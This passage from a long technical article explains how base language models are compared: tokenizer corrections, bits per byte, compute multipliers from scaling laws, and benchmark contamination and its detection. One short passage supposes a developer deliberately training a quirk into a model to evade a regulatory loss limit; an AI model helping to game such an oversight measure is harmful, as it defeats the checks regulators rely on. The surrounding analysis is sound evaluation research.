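| Mixtral 8x7B | 328,704 | 4.10 | 4.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 294,912 | 4.74 | 4.90 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 299,008 | 6.26 | 6.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 288,768 | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 299,008 | 9.80 | 10.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 288,768 | 10.20 | 10.20 |

Mixtral 8x7B appears to beat Gemma 3 27B comfortably, but falls slightly behind after correcting for tokenizer differences. The two Qwen models also lose their leads over the Llama models below them after the correction. WikiText-2 is a poor test of how good these models are because most developers train on Wikipedia, but the tokenizer effect is arithmetic and would appear on any text.

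The same effect could distort an agreement between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to any limit set in loss per token. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy, which is true for anyone who has the token counts. The effect can also matter within one company. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for the new tokenizer the company introduced with GPT-4o.

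Bits per byte does not correct for one small effect of the tokenizer. The same text can usually be split into tokens in several ways, and a model gives some probability to each, but the usual calculation counts only the one its tokenizer produces. This slightly overstates every model's loss, possibly by different amounts for different models. Taylor and McCoy mention a proposal to add up the probabilities of the possible tokenizations, which takes much more computation.

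### Marin's tool for comparing two models

Marin, an open project that trains language models, publishes software for such comparisons. According to Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis*, each model processes the same documents with its own tokenizer. The software assigns each token's loss to the bytes the token covers, so that the two models' losses refer to the same stretches of text. It reports results separately for each slice, a set of documents of one kind, such as tables or configuration files. The gap on a slice is the first model's bits per byte minus the second's, so a positive gap means that the first model predicts worse. Marin's developers enter their own model first, so positive gaps show its weaknesses.

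Scoring and comparison are separate steps. Scoring needs specialized chips and saves the results for each document, so a tester can score a model once and compare it with many others later. Comparison needs only an ordinary processor, and it produces a report and a file of the worst documents for someone to read.

The tool can score a text in two ways. Raw scoring counts every byte. In target-only scoring, each document has an input and a target, and the model reads both, but only the target's bytes count. This is useful when the part being tested is short. For instance, to test how well a model summarizes a table in a sentence, a tester would put the table in the input and the sentence in the target, so that the loss on the table's many numbers doesn't dominate the score.

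Marin's documentation lists four common ways for a comparison to go wrong:

- The target may also appear in the input, so that the model only has to copy it.
- The text may be laid out as a chat between a user and an assistant. Base models are sensitive to this, and the documentation recommends neutral separators such as a line break or an equals sign.
- The owner of an online dataset may change it between two tests, unless the tester specifies a fixed version.
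- A model may have seen the text in training, especially if it is code or comes from the web. The documentation advises treating a surprising result on a single document as a hypothesis until someone has checked where the document came from.

By default, the software scores at most 256 documents per dataset and 32 kilobytes of each. This limits the compute needed, but in such a small sample, a few odd documents can determine which model scores better.

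### Different texts, different winners

Marin reports the gap for each slice separately because one average can hide large differences. Paloma, a 2023 benchmark, made the case for reporting results this way. In *RUMO*, Bhagia, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) collected test text from 585 domains, from the *New York Times* website to a Reddit forum on depression. They took about 100,000 tokens or more from nearly every domain because small samples give unstable results.

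They then trained six one-billion-parameter models, each on a different popular collection of training text, after removing passages that overlapped with the test. The three models trained only on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had high perplexity on several sources, including a set of 100 programming languages and two broad collections that mix web pages with other material. On some of these sources, perplexity did not even fall steadily during training. Testing only on ordinary web pages would not have revealed the problem.

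Rankings of much larger models also depend on the text used. In Magic's tests, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra predicted private code slightly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.203 bits per byte against 0.202) but predicted worked mathematics considerably better (0.619 against 0.678).

Averaging losses over varied sources makes comparisons more reliable. Ivanov used three kinds of test text, each combining three datasets. The models' losses on the three mixes correlated strongly with one another, while their losses on individual datasets did not always correlate as well. A model that predicts most kinds of text better than another is probably the better predictor overall, but a lead on a single dataset is much weaker evidence.

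### What can still favour one model

A developer that chooses the test text also chooses which abilities count. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a report on a model of the same name, gives the formula the company uses to combine nearly 40 tests into one number. Code gets half the weight, science and engineering 17.5%, mathematics 17.5%, general knowledge 10% and other languages 5%. Code also makes up about 55% of the model's training text. The formula is sensible for a company that wants a good coding model, but it would be unfair for ranking that model against a general-purpose rival. When Microsoft compared its base model with others, it reported four tests separately. It left out the multilingual tests because they came from public sources, which Microsoft had kept out of its own training data but could not be sure rivals had kept out of theirs.

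Even text on a neutral subject can resemble one model's training data in its formatting. Developers extract plain text from web pages and PDFs with programs called parsers, which differ in how they write formulas, whether they keep page numbers, and whether they rejoin words broken at the end of a line. A model trained on one parser's output learns these patterns and predicts new documents from the same parser more easily. Magic therefore prepared its test documents with a different parser from the one in its training pipeline. This removed an advantage for its own models, though the new parser could still happen to format text like a competitor's.

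Text written by an AI model also biases the comparison, because models have recognizable styles. Magic's mathematics test consists of step-by-step solutions generated by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and filtered for correct answers. A base model trained on similar generated solutions would predict the phrasing better, whether or not it was better at mathematics. Moonshot's older Kimi K2 didn't obviously benefit from being related to K3, since it still did worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nemotron's large lead on this test alone is harder to interpret, and Magic didn't repeat the test with solutions written by people or by another model.

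In its tests of factual knowledge, Magic had another company's model reword or summarize the documents so that the models being tested could not score well just by reciting them. Nemotron still predicted some medical documents "shockingly well", and Magic suspects that Nemotron had memorized specific numbers and phrases that the rewording left unchanged.

The amount of preceding text also changes the loss. A model predicts the hundredth page of a novel better if it has the first ninety-nine, and it has no context at the start of an input. When a document is too long for one input, a tester can cut it into separate pieces, each scored without the earlier text, or into overlapping pieces, which gives every scored token some context but takes more computation. Some testers also join short documents to fill one input. Bhagia and colleagues required testers to keep documents in separate inputs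 and not to overlap pieces. Using the same method for every model matters more than which method the tester chooses.

The same limit can allow models different amounts of text if it is set in tokens. Marin's default limit is 4,096 tokens, which is about 12,300 bytes of text for model A in the earlier example and about 13,900 for model B. B has more preceding text to use when it predicts the later parts of a long document, so its lead may come partly from the limit. Setting the limit in bytes would avoid this.

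Repetitive text can also distort the average. Source files often begin with a standard licence notice, and many web pages carry the same menus and legal notices. Suppose a file of 1,000 tokens starts with a 200-token notice. Model C has memorised the notice, so its loss there is close to zero, while model D has a loss of 0.30 nats per token. On the remaining 800 tokens, which contain the real code, C has a loss of 0.65 and D has a loss of 0.60. Over the whole file, C's average is 0.52 and D's is 0.54, so C scores better even though it is worse at predicting the code.

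Bhagia and colleagues found a related pattern when they broke perplexity down by individual vocabulary items. Strings that occur in most domains largely determined the average, and the loss on some other strings rose as models grew. To detect memorized or highly repetitive text in its training sources, Microsoft AI measures how much of the improvement in loss between two checkpoints comes from tokens with a loss below 0.01 nats (a probability above 99%). If that share is high for a source, Microsoft AI limits how often the model sees the source again during mid-training. A tester could apply the same check when comparing a model with a rival, and report the gap with and without these tokens.

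### Turning a loss gap into a compute multiplier

Few people can tell whether a gap of 0.008 bits per byte is large. Developers often convert it to a compute multiplier, which expresses how many times more training compute one recipe would need to reach the same loss as another. The conversion depends on a scaling law, a curve that describes how loss falls as compute grows:

L = A · C^(−α) + E

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute, usually in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A sets the height of the curve and α sets how quickly it falls. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute because no model can predict text perfectly. A developer trains several models of different sizes with one recipe and finds the values of A, α and E that fit the results best. Solving for C gives the compute that this recipe needs for any loss above the floor:

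C = (A ÷ (L − E))^(1/α)

Suppose a new recipe reaches the loss L′ with compute C′. The old recipe's curve shows how much compute it would need to reach L′. Dividing that amount by C′ gives the multiplier, which Microsoft AI calls the efficiency gain. A value of 1.3 means the old recipe would need 30% more compute.

The formula has L − E in the denominator, so small errors in loss matter more as L approaches E. The table uses invented values, with A = 0.04, α = 0.3, E = 0.18 and compute in units of 10²² FLOPs.

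| Measured loss | Compute needed | Compute needed if the true loss is 0.001 lower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 10 | 12 | 19% |
| 0.190 | 102 | 144 | 42% |
| 0.185 | 1,024 | 2,154 | 110% |

The same 0.001 error in loss changes the compute estimate by a fifth when the loss is far from the floor, but more than doubles it when the loss is close. For small errors, the relative error in compute is roughly the error in loss divided by α × (L − E), where L − E is the distance from the floor. The floor is also uncertain, because nobody can observe it and developers have to infer it from how the curve flattens. A slightly different estimate of the floor changes every extrapolation beyond the largest model they trained.

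Real loss curves are flat enough that small errors in the loss matter. On private code, Magic's loss fell only from 0.202 to 0.194 bits per byte when it used about ten times more compute. Over that range, a difference of 0.001 corresponds to about a third more compute, so rounding the loss to three decimal places could by itself shift an estimate of compute by about 15%. Any of the biases in the choice of text could easily shift it further.

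Microsoft uses the multiplier to compare versions of its own recipe. It trains a series of models of increasing size with its current recipe and fits the curve to them. It then trains models with one change, keeping the test text and tokenizer the same, and compares their results with the curve. The multiplier for a change can still vary with the kind of text tested and the way compute is measured. When Microsoft increased the number of "experts", the specialized parts of a network of which only a few are active at a time, from 256 to 1,024, the multiplier was about 1.41 on general knowledge but 1.13 on other languages. Another change, to how the experts were arranged, had a multiplier of 1.03 when Microsoft counted FLOPs but 0.82 when it counted training time, because the new arrangement ran less efficiently on its hardware.

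Microsoft also measures gains at several model sizes, because results from small models can mislead. It compared a data mix with more code to one with more science and engineering. In small models, the science-heavy mix gave a lower loss on science text. But when Microsoft trained two larger models on about 20 trillion tokens each, the code-heavy mix overtook it on the same text about halfway through training. Microsoft suspects the cause was two science sources with many near-duplicates, which made up 11.8% of one mix and 0.3% of the other. A multiplier measured only on the small models would have favoured the wrong mix.

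Magic reverses the method by fitting a curve to its own models and placing each rival on the chart as a single point. The multiplier is the rival's training compute divided by the compute at which Magic's curve reaches the rival's loss. This is much weaker evidence about recipes, because one point can't show how the rival's recipe would do with more or less compute. The two companies' training data, tokenizers and architectures also all differ, so the result can't be traced to any one of them. Magic estimates the rival's compute as 6 × active parameters × training tokens, which leaves out some of the computation on long inputs.

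The rival's developers may also not have been aiming for the lowest loss for their compute. Companies often train a smaller model on far more text than would be most efficient, because it is cheaper to run for customers. For this reason, Microsoft AI typically uses 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter in its main training runs, but only 100 to 200 in most of its experiments on architecture. By Magic's figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro trained on about 675 tokens per active parameter. Its developers could probably have reached the same loss with less compute by training a larger model on less text. Part of the multiplier therefore reflects a business decision. Readers can't tell how large that part is, because Magic doesn't give the parameter and token counts of its own models.

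The result also depends on the choice of text. Magic's multiplier over DeepSeek V4 Pro ranges from 21 on mathematics papers to 127 on worked mathematics problems, and such a range is more informative than any single number from it.

### Loss or questions

Loss has practical advantages over benchmark questions. Microsoft AI prefers it for daily development because it takes little compute. The model doesn't have to write anything, and no second model has to judge the answers. Writing good questions takes experts several rounds of work, while almost any new text on a subject can serve as a first test of prediction. Loss also changes smoothly as a model improves. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 40%, its loss will fall, but its benchmark score may not change because a wrong answer may still be more likely. This makes loss especially useful for small models and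 early checkpoints.

Measuring loss avoids most problems with prompts because the model doesn't have to answer in a set format. Magic goes further and writes that loss "does not suffer from prompt sensitivity", which is true of plain documents but not of everything testers score. Marin's warning about chat layouts applies to loss too. Loss on a set of questions with target answers still partly measures whether the model recognizes the layout.

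The main objection is that predicting a text differs from being able to produce it. During the test, the model is always given the true preceding text, even after a wrong prediction. Microsoft counts this as an advantage, because a small mistake can't spoil the predictions that follow. In use, though, a model continues from its own output, and an early mistake in a proof can ruin the rest. Loss doesn't measure how often that happens or whether the model would detect the mistake. Raschka calls log-perplexity "not a task-solving success metric", although he finds it fascinating how well it still tracks perceived performance.

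Loss also weights every token equally, regardless of how much it matters. Suppose one step in a 2,000-token proof is decisive, and a model gives the correct symbol there a probability below 1%. This adds about 5 nats to the model's total loss, or 0.0025 nats per token on average. Slightly better predictions of punctuation could offset that.

A model can also have a terrible loss for reasons unrelated to ability. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every text containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be arbitrarily capable. Real models don't behave this way by accident, but a company subject to a loss limit might deliberately train a milder quirk into its model. A commenter on Davidmanheim's post thinks this would be easy and would barely reduce the model's useful abilities. Davidmanheim agrees about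 deliberate sabotage on a given dataset, but thinks a base model's loss is still harder to manipulate than most other measures.

Some researchers avoid using loss to compare models trained on different data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model recipes and training datasets from different years to see which had improved more. They decided they couldn't compare the resulting models by loss on one fixed text, because a model's training data affects which texts it predicts well. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. These gave noisier results, so they repeated some training runs to reduce the noise.

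The results from Paloma support the concern that testing on held-out text favors models trained on similar text. Switching to benchmarks doesn't remove this bias, because benchmark questions also resemble some training data more than others. A tester with the weights of two finished base models can measure their loss on several kinds of recent text and run the benchmarks too, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training either model. If the two methods rank the models differently, the next step is to check what data each model was trained on.

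## Test questions in the training data

Training data favours a model most directly when it contains the test questions. Base models train largely on web pages, and the questions in most well-known benchmarks are on the web, often with their answers. A model that was trained on a question may answer it from memory, a problem researchers call contamination. This is especially difficult to deal with when comparing models, because a developer can search its own training data for the questions but not a rival's.

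### What counts as contamination

Suppose a benchmark includes this question: "A baker sells 12 loaves each morning and 9 loaves each afternoon. How many loaves does she sell in 5 days?" A model's training data might contain the question alone, the question with its answer (105), a reworded or translated version, new problems generated from it, or just many other word problems about shops.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways test questions get into training data. Web crawls pick up the benchmark's own files, along with blog posts and teaching materials that work through the questions. Instruction datasets include similar questions and answers, and some developers add test questions on purpose. Restricting access to a benchmark doesn't fully protect it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that the questions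 can still get in through combined datasets or text generated by another model.

Nearly everyone counts a copy of a question with its answer as contamination. A question without its answer does less harm, since the model still has to solve it. Most researchers also count paraphrases and translations, but they disagree about how far to extend this. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues count any training example from which a model could learn enough to solve the test question. For example, one problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data contains a different function that does the same job, which counts even though the two have almost no wording in common. The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining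 data, and by this standard they found duplicates of every MBPP problem and of 76% of a set of contest problems from the website CodeForces. But flattening a list is a routine task that any large collection of code will include, so the definition covers a lot of ordinary programming text.

Researchers also disagree about whether training on official practice questions counts as contamination. Many benchmarks come with a training set of similar questions that developers may use. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts training on one random part of a benchmark and testing on another as contamination. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, use models fine-tuned on the official training set as their uncontaminated control group. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" only when the test questions themselves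 enter the training data, and calls other training aimed at a benchmark "benchmaxxing".

Data generated from the test questions seems to count as leaked test data. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half, and by just as much on the other half. It did not rise on a related set of detective puzzles, but these are a weak control because the model was near chance on them before fine-tuning. The model had apparently learned how MuSR problems work without improving much at reasoning in general.

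At the far end is text that shares only vocabulary and subject with the test. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how closely the word frequencies of a training corpus match those of a benchmark:

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the word w's share of all words in the benchmark, P(w) is its share in the corpus, and the sum runs over the benchmark's vocabulary. A lower value means a closer match. The researchers trained models from scratch on four public collections of text, at sizes from 400 million to 3.4 billion parameters, and tested them on ten benchmarks. Models trained on the corpus with the closer match generally scored higher. At the largest size, the measure ranked three corpora in the same order as the models' scores on all eight benchmarks in the main comparison.

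The same team then kept only the 20% of documents in one web corpus that best matched the vocabulary of seven tests. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this selection scored about 4.1 points higher on those tests than one trained on a random sample. When the team first removed documents that shared a 13-word sequence with the tests, the gain was still 3.4 points, so copied questions can't explain most of the gain. Few people would call this contamination, because the documents are ordinary web pages. Selecting documents this way could still decide a close comparison, and a search for leaked questions would not detect it.

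Spiesberger and colleagues found no gain from fine-tuning on text that was similar in subject to a test but did not duplicate its problems. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, because Spiesberger and colleagues changed only a short fine-tuning stage, while Kim and colleagues changed all of the pretraining text.

### Searching for copied text

A developer with access to the training data usually searches it for n-grams (sequences of *n* consecutive words or tokens) from the test questions. According to *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-3 team counted a question as contaminated if it shared even one n-gram with the training data, with *n* between 8 and 13 depending on the benchmark.

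The baker question has 21 words, so it contains 14 sequences of eight consecutive words. Ignoring punctuation and capitals, the table compares the question with four texts that might be in a training corpus.

| Text in the corpus | Longest shared sequence | Match at n = 8 | Match at n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 21 words | Yes | Yes |
| A copy with "the baker" in place of "she" | 16 words | Yes | Yes |
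| "Every morning a baker sells 12 loaves, and every afternoon she sells 9 more. What is her total for 5 days?" | 5 words | No | Yes |
| "Ana freezes 3 of her 10 loaves. How many loaves does she have left?" | 5 words | No | Yes |

The third text is the same problem with the same answer, but the eight-word filter misses it because the longest sequence it shares is five words, "a baker sells 12 loaves". Lowering the threshold to five words catches it, but also flags the text about Ana's loaves, which is a different problem. Both filters would miss a translation.

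Spiesberger and colleagues tested several published filters, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Ai2, on the duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates or 0.3% of the MBPP ones. These figures probably understate how well the filters work, because Ai2 had already filtered the data, removing the easy cases, and the researchers defined duplicates very broadly.

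A match can also be harmless. In a sample of one web corpus, Kim and colleagues found 13-word matches for 11% of BoolQ questions. But BoolQ gives the model a passage to read during the test, so having seen the passage before doesn't reveal whether the answer is yes or no.

Developers sometimes estimate the effect of contamination by comparing a model's score on the whole benchmark with its score on the questions that had no match in the training data. This gives only a correlation, because the matched questions may also be easier or harder than the rest.

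### Getting a model to recite the test

Outsiders who can't search a model's training data can check whether it knows the wording of the questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of a mathematics problem and counted how often they wrote the rest exactly. The researchers were investigating why reinforcement learning with random rewards improved the scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, but did little for Llama.

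The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly when given the first 60% of the text. The two AIME sets are 30-problem competition papers from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B (after post-training) | 7.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
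| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

It is very hard to guess the exact wording of half the problems in a benchmark, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B had almost certainly seen many of them. Its zeros on the 2025 problems support this, because skill at predicting mathematical prose would have helped there too. In an experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. The Qwen3 rows show that post-training can hide the evidence of exposure, which is one reason to run the test on base models.

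Wu and colleagues also reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated problems and Llama only 2.4%. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because Llama solved only 1.6% of the complete problems in the same set-up. The completion test also does not show how much of Qwen's score came from memory, since a model may be able to solve a problem it can also recite.

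A November 2026 study, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, applied a stricter test to four recent Chinese base models. The researchers gave each model an ordinary few-shot prompt and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write other questions from the same benchmark that were not in the prompt. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced its full text, its options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer, ignoring only differences in capitalization and spacing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark in their published order and reproduced the misspelling "examble".

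To see what this did to the ranking, the researchers recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked (%) | GSM8K leaked (%) | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 80.1 | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 4.4 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 5.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
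| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.8 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last after the adjustment, which is strong evidence that its original lead can't be trusted. The new average doesn't estimate its real ability, though, because it counts every leaked question as wrong, even those ERNIE could have solved anyway. On GSM8K, its score fell from 91.2 to 17.2, but only 19.9% of the questions had not leaked. ERNIE answered about 86% of those correctly, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. On OpenBookQA the figures are 97% and 99%. Either ERNIE is good at these tests without the leaks, or it had also seen the questions it didn't recite, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell which.

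The recitation test can also produce false alarms. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ by a single word, so a model that has just read one can write the other. This is why all four models appeared to leak 13–14% of it. The researchers also warn that a model may have seen a benchmark even if it recites none of it.

### Newly written questions

Another approach is to write new questions that resemble the old ones and see whether scores fall. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 arithmetic problems that Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned from human writers to match GSM8K (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

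The method depends on the new questions being as hard as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people finished an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

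Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. The leading models of 2024, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, though the relationship was loose. Even the models with large drops could do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

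A model whose score does not drop on new questions may still have trained on the old ones. Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that strong models had seen GSM8K but no longer needed to remember it, partly because the only Mistral model without a drop was the largest. This hardly matters when comparing models, because the drop measures how much a model's score gained from having seen the test questions.

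Rewording the old questions takes less work than writing new ones, but is less reliable. Xiao and Cheng tested this method on 74 models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated or kept clean. Even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded HellaSwag, so without a correction every model would have looked contaminated. The method detected none of the models trained on reworded questions, though a set of entirely new questions did.

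### Evidence from probabilities

Membership tests use the probabilities a model gives to a text's tokens to estimate whether the text was in its training data. One method, Min-K%, uses only the least likely tokens in a passage. If even these have fairly high probabilities, the passage may have been in the training data, or the model may just be good at predicting that kind of text. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), it is nearly impossible to detect whether a single item was in the pretraining data.

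A test of a whole benchmark can work better because it can use the order of the questions. If a model assigns a clearly higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones, that suggests it trained on the file, since nothing about the questions themselves should make the published order more likely. The test fails if the questions entered the training data one at a time, through forum posts or separate web pages. It would probably work on ERNIE, which recites questions in sequence.

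### How cleaning can tilt a comparison

With all these methods, a developer learns much more about its own model than about a rival's. Suppose companies A and B each have a model that would answer 60% of a 1,000-question test correctly if it had seen none of the questions in training. Copies of 200 of the questions, with answers, are on the web. A model trained on these copies answers 95% of the 200 correctly, and a model that has seen only a reworded version of a question answers it correctly 80% of the time.

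| What the companies do | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither removes the copies | 67 | 67 |
| A removes them and B does not | 60 | 67 |
| Both remove them, but A also trains on reworded versions of 150 questions | 63 | 60 |

In the first case, both scores are too high but the comparison is fair. In the second, A's careful work puts it 7 points behind an equally good model. In the third, A leads by 3 points because its filter missed the reworded questions, yet it can truthfully say it removed all matching text.

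A could instead keep its training data unchanged and drop the 200 questions from the test. This works well in the first case, where both models score 60 on the remaining 800. But if B's data also include 100 questions that A's data lack, B will score 64.4, and A has no way to find out which questions those are.

A test can also favour the newer of two models if it was published after the older one was trained but before the newer one was, because only the newer model's training data could include it. The 2025 AIME questions were not in the Qwen2.5 models' training data, but they may well be in the data of a model trained in 2026, along with their solutions.

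Publishing training data makes the imbalance worse, because outsiders can search only published data for test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found verbatim copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a logic test, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, which Ai2 publishes and has since corrected. They warn readers not to assume that Olmo is unusually contaminated. Nobody outside Alibaba can run the same search on Qwen's training data.

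Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on four benchmarks, first with the original questions and then with reworded ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Contamination seemed to have raised most scores by similar amounts, which would leave the rankings largely unchanged. In a simulation, giving half the models an unfair advantage did not change the ranking much until the advantage reached about 16 points.

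That is good evidence about leaderboards of that generation, which included Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, but weaker evidence about two closely matched models. A ranking of 47 models with very different abilities can stay almost the same while neighbouring models swap places, and a 3-point advantage is enough to reverse a 2-point gap. Contamination also differed greatly among the four models in the 2026 study.

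### Whether contamination matters at large scale

Meta estimated that contamination raised Llama 3's scores by up to 8 points on PIQA and up to 14 on HellaSwag. Some developers argue that a few leaked questions make no difference among trillions of tokens, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on GPT-4's results overall.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured the effect directly in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the web text used for pretraining, included each question between 4 and 144 times, and left out 10,000 other questions as a control. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, scored 52% on the questions left out, 68% on those included four times and 95% on those included 144 times.

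The gains shrank as the models read more fresh text. In one experiment, a small model saw the questions early in training, but even 144 copies gave no measurable advantage after it had trained on about 100 more tokens per parameter. The researchers also inserted four copies of four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B. Scores rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of the gain disappeared after another 13% of the remaining training. Forgetting depended on the text being new, since the small model kept part of its advantage when it instead read the same 100 million tokens repeatedly.

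In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with problems that require a written solution. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Accuracy stayed near that of an uncontaminated model with up to ten copies, but rose almost to the maximum with about 100. For the largest model, 100 copies would be about 2% of its training text, far more than a commercial model's training data would contain by accident. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorized the solutions without learning the mathematics.

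Loss was much more sensitive to leaked test questions than accuracy was. With a single copy of the test in the training data, almost all the models had a lower loss on it than the estimated loss of a model trained on clean data with unlimited compute. That estimate is an extrapolation from very small models, so its exact value is doubtful. But the result suggests that a leak too small to change a benchmark score could still distort a comparison of losses on the same text.

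Memorization can help a model even when a test question is reworded. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created programming tasks that required private information to solve, and fine-tuned models on that information for half the tasks. Accuracy on those tasks rose by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and by about as much on reworded versions. Rewording may matter less when a model has memorized a short fact than when it has memorized a long solution.

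Test questions seen late in training are a particular concern, because the model sees little new text after them. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples, including four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR problems. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other MuSR problems than models fine-tuned without the rewritten versions. For Olmo 3, about half of that gap arose because the model fine-tuned without them got worse. The experiment resembles mid-training or post-training more than the early part of a long pretraining run.

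Current training runs should make models more likely to forget test questions. By Magic's figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro trained on more than thirty times as many tokens per active parameter as the models in which Bordt and colleagues saw large effects from contamination. A single copy of a question early in such a run probably adds nothing to the score. Developers should still check, because popular benchmarks exist in many copies and may appear in the last stage of training. Qwen2.5 and ERNIE could still reproduce large parts of well-known tests at the end of pretraining, and outsiders cannot tell whether the questions had appeared very often or very late in training.

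## Practice for the test in late training, and what base scores predict

A developer can prepare a model for a test without showing it any of the questions. Training on thousands of other multiple-choice questions, or on worked solutions to similar arithmetic problems, teaches a model how such tests work and some of what they cover. Developers do most of this in mid-training, and many call the result a base model. A gap between two base models' scores may therefore come from different amounts of practice, and it may disappear in post-training, when both models get much more of it.

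### What developers add in mid-training

Ai2 published the sources of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's mid-training mix. About a third of the mix is ordinary text, and much of the rest resembles the tests that Ettinger and colleagues use to evaluate the model.

| Type of text | Share of the mix |
|---|---|
| Web pages and academic documents | 32.5% |
| Code | 20.0% |
| Worked mathematics | 19.2% |
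| Question-answer pairs | 13.9% |
| Long step-by-step reasoning, mostly written by other models | 8.3% |
| Instructions with responses | 6.1% |

Ai2 made some of the question-answer pairs by having OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite Reddit discussions as multiple-choice questions in seven layouts. In a short trial, replacing half the web text with these questions raised the MMLU score by about 3 points. Ai2 also generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 practice problems that come with MATH, and added solutions. A trial with this data raised scores by 13 points on MATH and 14 on GSM8K, compared with the same model before the trial. A collection that Ai2 reused from the earlier OLMo 2 raised the GSM8K score by 38 points. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists GSM8K's own practice problems in that collection, though they make up only 2.7 million of its 10.7 billion tokens.

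Other developers do much the same. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose last pretraining stage included paraphrased practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks. According to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), instruction-style data made up 20% of the last stage for Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which removed dangerous biology from a model's training data, added instruction-like text specifically to make its models familiar with the form of the tests. This was reasonable, since a model's failure on a biology test doesn't show whether the filtering worked if the format confused the model.

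Ettinger and colleagues kept such data out of the main part of pretraining, partly because it has "an outsized impact on evaluation results" and would have hidden the effects of other sources. Two lopsided versions of their mid-training mix show how large the impact can be. With extra mathematics, code and reasoning but no question-answer or instruction data, the model averaged 60.8 on mathematics and 69.6 on non-science multiple-choice questions. With extra web text, questions and instructions but no mathematics, code or reasoning, it averaged 27.5 on mathematics and 78.1 on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of data for the last 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the model's training, could therefore change its mathematics score by 33 points.

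### Two checkpoints with the same name

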